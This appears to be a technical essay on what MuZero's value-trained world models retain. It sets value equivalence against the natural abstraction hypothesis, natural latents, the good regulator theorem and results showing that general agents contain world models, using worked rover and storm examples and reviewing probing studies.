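Using search to produce better training targets and using it to collect better training data each added about 20 percentage points. Search at test time made a large difference in only two tasks, 9x9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum. In the other tasks, the trained policy network performed nearly as well without search.

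In most tasks, looking only a few steps ahead during training produced policies about as good as those from a full search, and a two-step search did surprisingly well even in Go. Similarly, Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that an agent could learn to play Ms. Pac-Man effectively with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, although more simulations still raised its score considerably.

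Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether planning helps an agent cope with new situations, a common argument for having a model. They trained agents on different numbers of mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and then tested them on mazes they had not seen. Planning could make up for small differences from the training mazes if the model was good enough, but it did not produce strong performance in unfamiliar ones. This agrees with what He and colleagues later found, since a model that is accurate only near its training data can't help much far from it.

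The two studies differ on how much search adds to a trained agent. He and colleagues found that search gave substantially better play than sampling moves from the policy prior in their three games, while Hamrick and colleagues saw a large benefit in only two of eight tasks. He and colleagues suggest that the policy networks in the earlier study may have been close to optimal, which would leave little for search to improve. If so, the benefit of search at test time depends on how far training has progressed as well as on the game.

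### What the model may be for

He et al. suggest that MuZero's model may work mainly as part of a larger network for estimating values and policies. A search that combines many evaluations from the model is a more powerful way to compute an estimate than the single network pass in ordinary Q-learning. Other researchers have used model-free methods to train networks whose structure resembles planning, and these networks did well in puzzles that require planning, even though nothing in them has to model the environment accurately.

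Jinke He and colleagues speculate that the model enriches the estimates, but existing experiments don't settle this. The Q-learning version of MuZero did much worse on Ms. Pac-Man, but it lost the policy targets that search provides as well as the model, and Schrittwieser and colleagues conjectured that the missing targets caused the difference. Hamrick and colleagues also found search important, since using it only to compute these targets raised the median score from 46.7% to 68.5%. They credit some of the improvement to training a model over several steps, which fits He and colleagues' suggestion.

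The explanations are partly compatible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that search and training improve each other, and a model that is right for a few steps near the current policy is enough to sustain this cycle. At each stage, the search only has to find a slightly better policy. The agent then plays that policy, and training on the new games corrects the model for the states the policy now reaches. A model can therefore support steady improvement even when it is far from value equivalent for all policies.

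The measurements come from small agents. He et al. trained their Breakout agents for 500,000 steps, using a setup designed for learning from little data, and the other two games are simple control problems. They caution that their conclusions may not apply to agents trained with additional losses, which could make the model more accurate when data are scarce. Larger agents might have better models, but outside researchers can't easily check because DeepMind never released the original MuZero code.

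If the same pattern holds in larger agents, it is harder to determine what a value-trained model leaves out. An experienced agent in the storm game almost never steers into the rocks, so its recent training data contain few collisions. Its model may therefore predict collisions badly, even though they greatly affect the score and a model that is value-equivalent for all policies would have to get their values right. The same model might track the storm quite well, because the storm is on the screen in every game. When a probe can't recover some fact from unrolled latent states, planning may not need that fact, or the fact may only have seldom mattered in the agent's own play.

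## What natural abstractions predict a planning agent will keep

Under value equivalence, what a model must represent depends on the agent's rewards, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis emphasizes how widely a fact leaves traces in the world. The two ideas therefore seem to give opposite predictions about the storm, though Wentworth's own caveats bring them closer together.

### What survives at a distance

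Wentworth first asked how much of a system's detail matters far away from it. The atoms in a turning gear have an enormous number of positions and velocities, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth explains such cases by comparing the world to the party game in which players whisper a message down a line.

The line of players corresponds to a chain of variables $X_0\to X_1\to X_2\to\cdots$, in which each variable depends only on the one before. The *mutual information* $I(X_0;X_n)$ measures how much information $X_n$ contains about $X_0$. It can't rise along the chain, because no player can restore what an earlier one lost, and it can't fall below zero. It must therefore level off once the information that keeps leaking away is gone, and from then on each variable passes on everything it still carries about $X_0$.

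Suppose the message has two bits, and each player has a 1% chance of flipping the first bit but always repeats the second correctly. The first bit is right 91% of the time after 10 players, 57% after 100, and 50.1% after 300, which is hardly better than guessing, while the second is still right after any number of players.

The theorem describes behavior in the limit of infinite distance, and a planning agent operates far from that limit. MuZero unrolls its model for five steps in training, and after five players even the leaky bit is 95% reliable. Wentworth accepts that a useful theory has to cover finite distances. The theorem also doesn't bound how much information survives, since a chain could pass on a million-pixel photograph. Wentworth at first treated the result as nearly a proof that the surviving summaries are small, but later agreed that this was too strong.

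### Existing in the world and appearing in a learner

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* claims that small summaries of the world exist and match the concepts people use, and that many kinds of learners will converge on those summaries. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, because some learners may have no use for the summaries.

An early experiment by Wentworth tested the claim about the world. It used a randomly connected network of variables with linear links and Gaussian noise, and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information they shared had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. This supports the claim that small summaries exist in one simple kind of system. The experiment could not test the rest of the hypothesis, because no agent learned anything and people have no concepts for parts of a random network.

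The evidence that different learners arrive at the same abstractions is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many interpretable concepts, and that merging different networks often works. But networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, have learned different ways of solving simple problems in group theory. Much of the favourable evidence comes from people and from networks trained on human language or pictures. MuZero learns from rewards and its own search, so it is a harder test.

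Wentworth doesn't expect every agent to use every natural abstraction. Wentworth thinks an alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, because indifference has much the same effect as a lack of data. On this version of the hypothesis, an agent indifferent to the weather may have no concept of weather either. Only a stronger version, in which learners acquire the same summaries whatever their goals, predicts that MuZero will represent the storm.

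The weaker version still claims that the available abstractions form a roughly discrete set. An agent may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but should not have a slightly different concept. Its goals then affect which abstractions it picks, but not which ones are available.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell replace the idea of distance with two conditions on a variable $\Lambda$ and two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$:

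$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition, *mediation*, means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part provides any more information about the other. The second, *redundancy*, means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. In a gas at equilibrium, the temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and once that reading is known, the motion of the molecules in one region provides almost no information about the motion in the other.

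Earlier versions of the theory required only that $\Lambda$ be recoverable with any single part missing. With two parts, this is the same as requiring that $\Lambda$ be recoverable from either part alone, but with many parts it is a weaker requirement than recovery from each part alone. For example, any 999 of 1,000 rolls of a loaded die give a good estimate of its bias, but a single roll gives a very poor estimate. Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

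The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. To prove this for two parts, suppose $\Lambda$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, and either part alone determines $\Lambda'$. Given $\Lambda$, the copies of $\Lambda'$ computed from $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, but they are also always equal. Independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant, so $\Lambda'$ is constant given $\Lambda$, which means $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

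The theorem tolerates small errors, as one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples shows. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, unless the coin is close to fair. Averaged over all possible biases, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

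Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each has a latent variable that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The theorem also guarantees that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses. Only a natural latent gives this guarantee, because Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable, and Alice's must be recoverable from each of them.

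In this form, the theory requires each part to determine the latent exactly or nearly exactly. An earlier version used *stochastic* natural latents, which only require each part to contain all the information about the latent that the other part has. The online introduction to *Natural Latents* explains that this weaker definition gave less satisfying guarantees. But it is easier to test on data, because researchers only have to look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* argues that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one with a comparable error. The first proof contained an invalid step, and a new proof appeared in August 2026.

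MuZero doesn't meet the conditions of the guarantee if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are parts of the screen. It doesn't predict pixels, so it has no pixel predictions that could match another agent's, and its latent state doesn't have to account for why one part of the screen resembles another.

Wentworth and Lorell also give two informal reasons to expect convergence. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that allow the prediction. A system that must handle unreliable inputs should track them too, because it can recover them when one input fails. The first reason applies poorly to MuZero, which doesn't predict observations, and the second applies only to facts useful to MuZero.

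### Weather, terrain and a lock

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss value-trained models, and the papers on value equivalence came out before natural latents were defined. The following comparison is therefore reasoning from the definitions rather than a published result.

Suppose a rover with a front camera and a rear camera is driving towards a gate. Both cameras show the weather, which is wet or dry, and the terrain, which is sand or rock. The weather never affects the score, but each move over rock loses the rover 1 point. A small dial on the gate shows whether it is locked, and the dial appears only in the front camera's image. The rover needs three moves to reach the gate. On the fourth it tries to go through, which earns 10 points if the gate is unlocked and nothing otherwise.

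The natural latent for the two cameras is the weather and terrain together. Weather alone satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the two images still share information about the terrain after the weather is known. The lock fails redundancy because the rear camera's image contains no information about it. An agent that had to explain everything the images have in common would need to track the weather and terrain but could ignore the lock.

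Value equivalence leads to a different answer. With a discount of 0.9, the 10 points at the gate are worth $0.9^3\times10=7.29$ at the start. On sand, the rover's position is worth 7.29 if the gate is unlocked and 0 if it is locked. A model that merges these two situations must give them the same value $v$. The errors $|7.29-v|$ and $|v|$ add up to at least 7.29, so one of them must be at least 3.645.

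An error of this size can change the rover's decision. Suppose the rover could turn back for a certain reward worth 5, and the gate is unlocked half the time. A rover that can tell the settings apart goes on when the gate is unlocked and turns back when it is locked, for an average of 6.145. A rover that merges them values the gate at 3.645, so it always turns back and gets 5.

The terrain matters for the same reason. Three moves over rock lower the return by $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$, so merging sand and rock would cause an error of at least 1.355 in one of them. Merging wet and dry weather causes no error, by the earlier theorem about features on which no value depends, as long as the chosen policies don't respond to the weather. A model only has to represent the lock if at least one of the policies tries the gate.

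Value equivalence requires the right value in every state, but MuZero's loss is an average over recorded games, so training puts less weight on the lock than the definition does. If the gate is unlocked in half of the games, ignoring the lock adds at least 13.3 to the average squared error of the value. If the gate is unlocked in one game in a hundred, ignoring the lock adds as little as 0.53, even though the unlocked gate is worth just as much in that game.

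### The choice of parts

The lock may be a natural latent for two moments in time, although it is not one for the two cameras. Wentworth and Lorell describe a process in which one component of the state almost certainly stays the same over some period while another becomes thoroughly mixed. They expect the lasting component to be approximately a natural latent between the start and the end of the period. If the terrain and the lock stay fixed while the weather changes at random, and the dial is in view at both moments, the terrain and the lock together are the natural latent across time.

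Unlike this changeable weather, the steady storm front in the ship game links distant moments as well as different parts of the screen.

| Variable | Shared by two views at one moment? | Shared by two distant moments? | May a value-equivalent model drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable weather | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terrain | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lock | No | Yes | No |
| Steady storm front | Yes | Yes | Yes |

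Dividing the rover's world by time picks out the same variables as value equivalence. The storm front shows that this is a coincidence, because it lasts but doesn't affect the score. The storm front is a better test case than changeable weather because it belongs to the natural latent under both divisions.

The parts don't have to be places or times. Let $X_1$ be everything the rover has observed so far and $X_2$ the rewards it will receive if it drives to the gate and tries it. The rewards reveal the terrain and the lock, but not the weather. If the rewards are deterministic and the model predicts them perfectly, its latent state determines them and therefore mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the latent state must then also determine the terrain and the lock. With this choice of parts, the theory of natural latents agrees with value equivalence about all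 the variables in the table.

Natural abstractions and value equivalence no longer agree on what to keep when rewards involve chance. Suppose a sign shows whether the gate always gives 5 points or gives 0 or 10 points with equal probability. The expected reward is 5 in both cases, so a value-equivalent model can ignore the sign. But the sign is a natural latent between observations and rewards, because the reward also reveals which kind of gate it was. MuZero may retain more than value equivalence requires. In Atari, it predicts a probability for each size of reward, and it would have to distinguish the two kinds of gate to learn those probabilities accurately.

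Critics of the hypothesis have objected that too much depends on how a system is divided into parts. Suppose two particles are either both near position 1 or both near position −1. We can infer roughly where one particle is from the position of the other, so the positions share information. We can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance is small whether the centre is near 1 or −1, so these two variables share no information, although both descriptions are common in physics.

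Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours variables that belong to a single patch of space over variables that mix distant ones. The critics remained doubtful because the centre of mass is a reasonable thing to describe, even though it combines distant patches. For the rover, Wentworth's reply may justify treating the two cameras as separate parts. It doesn't explain why a learner should keep the information the cameras share rather than the information observations share with rewards. MuZero's loss trains the model to keep the information about rewards.

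The claim that abstractions form a discrete set leads to another disagreement. Suppose the rover's score depends on the ground only through its slope plus twice its softness. A value-equivalent model can store that sum without storing slope or softness separately. If slope and softness are separate natural abstractions with nothing between them, the agent should represent each on its own. Finding the sum in a latent state without either component would count against even the weaker version of the hypothesis, whereas failing to find the weather would not.

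### Permission to discard and pressure to discard

MuZero's designers deliberately chose a loss that lets the model discard the weather, but a loss can permit this without favoring it. An example with two adjustable weights is enough to show the difference.

Let $x$ be 1 in wet weather and −1 in dry weather. The encoder stores $wx$ in the latent state, and the value output adds $uwx$ to an otherwise correct prediction, where $w$ and $u$ are learned weights. The weather has no effect on the true value, so the squared error is $(uwx)^2=u^2w^2$, and training reduces it until $uw=0$. This removes the weather from the latent state if $w$ reaches zero, but if only $u$ does, the weather is still stored there and has no effect on the predicted value.

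With very small training steps, $w^2-u^2$ stays constant, so the starting weights decide which of these happens. Starting from $w=1$ and $u=0.6$, training ends at $w=0.8$ and $u=0$, and a probe could still read the weather perfectly. Starting from $w=0.6$ and $u=1$, it ends at $w=0$ and $u=0.8$, and the weather has disappeared. Both outcomes have zero loss. Training on this loss removes the weather's influence on the prediction, and any removal of the weather itself is a side effect.

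If the rover's latent state had room for only two of the three facts, training would favour dropping the weather, because leaving it out would not increase the loss, while leaving out the terrain or the lock would. Wentworth and Lorell expect narrow channels to favour natural latents, but that depends on what has to pass through the channel. A narrow channel makes a model that predicts one camera's image from the other's more likely to keep the weather, but makes a value-trained model more likely to drop it. MuZero's latent states have room to spare, so this effect is probably weak in practice.

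MuZero's penalty on large weights, a form of *regularisation*, also shrinks the weights that carry unused information, but slowly. With a penalty constant of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, for example, plain gradient descent shrinks an otherwise unused weight by two millionths of its value per step, so halving it takes about 350,000 steps. Even then, a probe can recover the information by doubling its own weight. Adding random noise to the latent state would be more effective because it would mask a weak signal, but MuZero's original design doesn't include it.

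The order in which a network learns features also matters. Suppose a linear model learns by gradient descent, and one useful feature appears identically in 100 pixels while another appears in a single pixel. The model learns the first about 100 times as fast, because each step adjusts 100 weights in the same direction. Facts that leave traces in many places therefore tend to be learned sooner, even under a loss that counts only reward. The rover would probably learn about the terrain long before the lock, and if training stopped early, its model might lack the lock even though omitting it causes large errors. This is the most direct way a value-trained agent might come to favour natural abstractions.

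Being widespread doesn't make the weather more likely to be represented in the same way, because the loss doesn't train the network to compute features that never improve a prediction. To represent the speed of a storm front, the network would have to compare several frames. If a trained agent doesn't represent that speed, the network may never have computed it, rather than having computed and discarded it.

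### Why the weather may remain

The rover may need to detect the weather to recognise the terrain, even though the weather has no effect on the score. Wet sand is darker than dry sand, so an encoder that ignored the weather could mistake wet sand for rock. Once the encoder has identified the terrain, later layers can drop the weather, but the loss doesn't specifically train them to.

The dynamics function never receives an image, so it doesn't need the weather to interpret one. If unrolling preserves the weather, that is probably because the function copies forward whatever it doesn't change. MuZero's networks make such copying easy because they consist largely of *residual blocks*, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. Information then passes through unless the learned corrections happen to cancel it.

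Arbitrary preferences in the policy targets could also preserve the weather. But none of these mechanisms involves the convergence that Wentworth describes. They would preserve a meaningless pattern of dead pixels as readily as a storm front, provided the pattern reached the encoder in the same way. To support the strong version of the hypothesis, the latent state would have to preserve compact, widely shared facts better than other irrelevant details that were equally easy to copy. A fair experiment would put both in the background and compare how well the latent state preserves each.

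How the latent state stores a fact also matters. The theorems about natural latents concern only information, and critics point out that information can be present but unusable. A good cipher, for example, preserves everything in a message but makes it unreadable without the key. Similarly, even if one agent's latent state determines another's, translating between them might be impractically hard. Wentworth agrees that the theory needs an account of how minds and networks encode abstractions.

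A powerful probe creates the opposite problem. If the latent state contains rough copies of several frames, the probe could compute the front's speed from them even though the agent never did. Decoded images have a similar weakness. The choice of game also matters. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* found that unrolled states matched real ones better in board games than in Atari, but most of what is on a board could affect the result.

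The rover's model can leave out the weather partly because the rover has only one task. If the rover might later have to collect rainwater, its model would need to include the weather.

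## How a wider range of goals forces a fuller model

If the rover also has to collect rainwater, its model must give the right values for both jobs. An error about the weather that did no harm in the first job can make the rover fail at the second.

### From many rewards to one transition matrix

For a fixed policy, let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state (row) to each next state (column). Let $r$ be the column of rewards and $v$ the column of values. The values satisfy $v=r+\gamma Pv$, and solving for $v$ gives

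$$v=r+\gamma Pr+\gamma^2P^2r+\cdots=(I-\gamma P)^{-1}r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1.

One reward function supplies one equation per state, but each row of $P$ has $|S|-1$ free probabilities. Now take $|S|$ reward functions, none of them a weighted sum of the others. Put them side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$, and put their value functions side by side as the columns of $V$. Then $(I-\gamma P)V=R$. Since $V$ is invertible,

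$$P=\frac{1}{\gamma}\big(I-RV^{-1}\big)$$

A model that has the right rewards and gives the right values for all of them must therefore have the right $P$. If the policy always takes the same action, $P$ contains the transitions for that action, so one such policy per action determines the whole transition rule. Grimm and colleagues proved the same collapse to a single model for a full set of functions, and here the functions come from the rewards.

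For example, in a two-state version of the rover's world, the weather is wet or dry, the discount is 0.8, and the rover always drives. Wet weather stays wet with probability 0.75, and dry weather turns wet with probability 0.5. The table compares the true model with one in which the weather never changes. Each entry gives the value in wet weather, then in dry weather.

| Job | True model | Frozen weather |
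|---|---|---|
| Driving: 1 point per move | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Rainwater: 1 point per move in wet weather | 3.75, 2.5 | 5, 0 |

The driving job gives the same values whatever the weather does, but the rainwater job fixes the weather probabilities exactly. In wet weather, $3.75=1+0.8\times3.4375$, so the average next value must be 3.4375. This is three quarters of the way from 2.5 to 3.75, so the probability of wet weather next must be 0.75. In dry weather, the average next value must be 3.125, which is halfway between the same two values, so the probability of wet weather next must be 0.5.

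The frozen model would also lead to bad decisions. If the rover could leave in dry weather for another job worth 2, a planner using the frozen model would leave, although waiting for rain is worth 2.5.

The rover's policy in this example ignores the weather. With a single reward that doesn't depend on the storm, a model has to track the storm only if some policy responds to it. Adding a second reward can require the model to track the storm even if no policy responds to it.

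The number of rewards matters less than what they depend on. If a hundred driving tasks all ignore the weather, a model trained on them could still treat the weather as constant, just as it could with one such task. But a model that predicts a single next state may not need a full set of rewards. In the maze that Letcher and colleagues describe, a few more goals in different places would distinguish the squares that a model with one goal can confuse, much as distances from several landmarks fix a position on a map.

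### The good regulator theorem and its repair

The idea that successful control requires a model is much older than MuZero. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered regulators, devices such as thermostats that act on a system to keep some outcome steady. They claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning it has the same structure.

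Wentworth argued in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that Conant and Ashby's proof shows much less than their claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, and it concludes only that the best regulator without needless randomness always responds to the same state in the same way. By that standard, a device that copies its input is a model, and so is one that gives the same response to every input. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues also note in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (2025) that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which is practical evidence against the broad claim.

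Wentworth's repair adds a delay. The regulator first receives some data $X$ and stores a summary $M$. It then receives more data $Y$, which determine the game it has to play, and it chooses an action using only $M$ and $Y$. Because the regulator makes the summary before $Y$ arrives, $M$ has to contain whatever could matter in any of the possible games.

For example, suppose the rover looks at the sky in the morning and learns the chance of rain. In the afternoon it learns the penalty for putting out a water tank, which earns 1 point if it rains. It should put out the tank if the chance of rain exceeds the penalty. If the penalty is always 0.5, the rover can treat a 60% chance and a 90% chance alike. If the penalty might be 0.75, it has to remember which of the two it was. If the penalty could be any number between 0 and 1, it has to remember the exact probability.

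Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to store what it needs from the first.
- The regulator stores as little information as it can without playing worse.
- The set of games is rich enough that whenever two observations imply different probabilities for the system's state, the best play differs in at least one game.

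Under these conditions, $M$ is equivalent to the *posterior distribution*, the probability of each state of the system given $X$. The regulator may encode these probabilities in any form. Wentworth was unsure whether a related result held for regulators that have imperfect knowledge of the system and minimize the entropy, or unpredictability, of the outcome. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

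To play optimally across a rich set of games, an agent needs a summary that contains the posterior, and the limit on storage leaves no room for anything else. MuZero's latent state has spare capacity, so the theorem can at most indicate what that state must include. It gives no reason to expect other information to be absent.

A single game can contain many games in Wentworth's sense. MuZero computes the root latent state before its search tries any moves, and each line of play may depend on different facts about the position. In chess, a pawn at the edge of the board may matter in only one line, but the latent state has to include it for the search to evaluate that line correctly. The latent state doesn't have to include the storm, because it matters in no line of play.

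The theorem also doesn't favour natural abstractions over other information. If there were a game about every raindrop, the summary would have to describe every raindrop. A compact summary is enough only if the possible games depend on a small part of the information. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect this for games about distant parts of the world.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

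*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result that makes no assumptions about memory or architecture. The result concerns an agent that receives a goal as input and chooses actions to achieve it. If the agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its choices alone determine an approximate model of the environment.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its rules never change. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain square and then making a certain move, or a choice between several such sequences. Its *depth* $n$ is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times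 the best achievable chance.

For any transition with true probability $p$, the agent's choices then determine an estimate $\hat p$ that satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An observer can extract the estimate by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose the rover can climb a sandy bank with probability 0.3 on each attempt. Its first action commits it to one of two outcomes, succeeding at most $k$ times in ten attempts or more than $k$ times. Its goal is then to make the ten attempts, returning to the foot of the bank after each, and achieve the outcome it chose.

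| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 1 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most 3 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 4 |

A perfect agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at $k=3$, so the estimate is $3/10=0.3$. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse bet, but only if that bet's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It could therefore switch at $k=2$, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. The procedure doesn't need access to the agent's internals, and it uses only a small set of simple goals for each transition.

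Greater competence and deeper goals both tighten the bound. Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, at which a perfect agent's model is guaranteed to have an error of at most 0.145. At a depth of 2,001, the limit falls to 0.0145. Even an agent with only 1% of the best achievable chance of success would need a model accurate to within 0.05 if it maintained that level on goals of depth about 16,800.

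Rare transitions are an exception. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at a depth of 21 is about 0.03, three times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without representing such a transition as possible.

Short-sighted agents are also exempt. If every goal has to be achieved on the very next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. It would choose the same action whether the two options had a 60% and 20% chance of success or a 90% and 10% chance. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no useful bound on any transition probability. MuZero isn't exempt, because its value targets reflect rewards hundreds of steps away.

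The theorem is about the information in a policy. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the agent plans with a model. It also does not show that a probe could read the model from the agent's latent states.

### How far the result extends

A single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and the goal, without memory, cannot maintain any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get deeper. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that is 99% as likely as a perfect one to complete each subgoal is only 37% as likely to complete 100 in a row. The guarantee of an arbitrarily accurate model at great depth therefore doesn't apply to such agents.

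Lu and colleagues instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on those goals must estimate that transition accurately, even if it is wrong about others. Such uneven accuracy fits what He and colleagues measured in MuZero, whose models were most accurate near the agent's own play. However, the certification procedure compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so it requires an environment whose rules are already known.

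Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxed the assumption differently, by requiring good performance only on average over a set of prediction tasks. The result also covers agents that choose at random and agents that cannot see the full state. The latter must remember the differences between past observations that affect the predictions they are tested on. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, as in the storm example.

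Nayebi also shows that, under further assumptions that rule out unnecessary distinctions, any two agents that perform almost perfectly must make the same distinctions relevant to their decisions, although they may encode them differently. This result resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis, but the convergence comes from the tasks. It doesn't imply that a model trained on the ship's score will agree about the storm with a model trained on the screen.

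Extensions of the theorem to partial observation are relevant because MuZero receives screen images rather than the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the hidden states. The agent needs to know the hidden probabilities to choose the better bet, and can then achieve the goal by moving at random without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden world.

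Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* covers a setting closer to a video game. It shows that if the environment can restart, an agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. In the storm game, such an agent would have to predict the front as well as the ship.

### Where an agent trained on one game falls

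A standard MuZero agent meets almost none of these conditions. It has one reward function and accepts no goal as input, so it can't be offered the bets. Its policy still contains some information about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that, for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning the optimal policy for one reward function provides exactly $n\log_2 m$ bits. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while the transition rule has 1,900 free probabilities.

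The calculation assumes that every possible transition rule is equally likely at the outset. Almost every environment drawn this way has a single optimal policy, so the right action in each state reveals something about the transition rule. Environments with a completely irrelevant part have probability zero under this assumption. The storm game is one such environment, so its optimal policy could reveal nothing about how the front moves.

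MuZero also learns values, and exact values can be much more informative than choices. The two values in the rainwater job determined both weather probabilities, whereas the best action in each state would only have narrowed them down. But values are informative only about the features that affect them. An Atari score may depend on several things, such as collecting fruit and avoiding enemies, but an irrelevant background affects none of them.

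Richens and colleagues tested their theorem on agents that could pursue many goals in an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and randomly generated transitions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the training ten times with different data. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. Yet the average error of the extracted model fell as the goal depth $n$ that the agents could handle increased, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the rate in the theorem.

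This is encouraging evidence that average competence is enough, at least on a small scale. We can infer little from it about the storm, because any state in the agents' environment could be part of a goal, so nothing there was irrelevant. The agents also saw the full state directly and did not have to learn a latent state from images.

The experiments on MuZero are less direct evidence because they didn't change the reward. Grimm and colleagues gave it more policies to evaluate, and Hamrick and colleagues gave it unfamiliar mazes. Theoretical work covers new environments and new goals separately. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that copes with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Richens and colleagues later showed that adapting to new environments can require causal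 knowledge that achieving new goals does not.

How well a model trained on one game's score would work for a new reward depends on which facts the new reward involves. If the ship's new task were to stay close to the rocks, the model would already track most of the relevant facts, and researchers could keep the dynamics function and train a new reward and value output. If the new task were to follow the storm front, they would have to rely on whatever information about the storm happened to remain in the latent state, because retraining the outputs could not restore information that the encoder had dropped.

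An experiment could separate the effect of having more tasks from the effect of having different ones. One MuZero agent would train on ten rewards that all ignore the storm, and another on nine of those and one that depends on the front. If only the second agent could predict the front accurately after several unrolled steps, the difference in tasks would explain the result. If both could, something else would be keeping the front in the model, and the natural abstraction hypothesis would be one possible explanation.

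## What decoding and probing of latent states have shown

To find out whether a trained agent can predict the storm front, researchers would have to read the front's position from the agent's latent states. They have already read other facts from the latent states of MuZero and similar agents by plotting the states, decoding them into pictures and training probes on them. Most of these facts affected the score, so an agent should keep them under either value equivalence or the natural abstraction hypothesis.

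### Mountain Car with four latent numbers

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, but its engine is too weak for it to drive straight up, so it has to swing back and forth to gain speed. The car's position and velocity describe the state completely. In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues gave MuZero these two numbers as its observation and a latent state of only four numbers. They projected the latent states into three dimensions and plotted them.

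Before training, the latent states for all positions and velocities nearly coincided, but they spread out as the agent learned. Near the end of training, they formed a curved sheet on which the original grid of positions and velocities was still visible, though stretched in some parts and compressed in others. The four-dimensional latent states therefore contained most of the information in the true state, although no term in the loss measured this.

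The value function had distorted the layout of Mountain Car states in the latent space. In the true state space, high-value and low-value states are often neighbours. For example, a car near the top with just enough speed is about to finish, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again. In the latent space these states were far apart, with low values at one end and high values at the other. De Vries and colleagues describe this as grouping states that are a few moves apart. They add that such states also have similar values in Mountain Car, so the plots can't show whether the network grouped states by value or by the number of moves between them.

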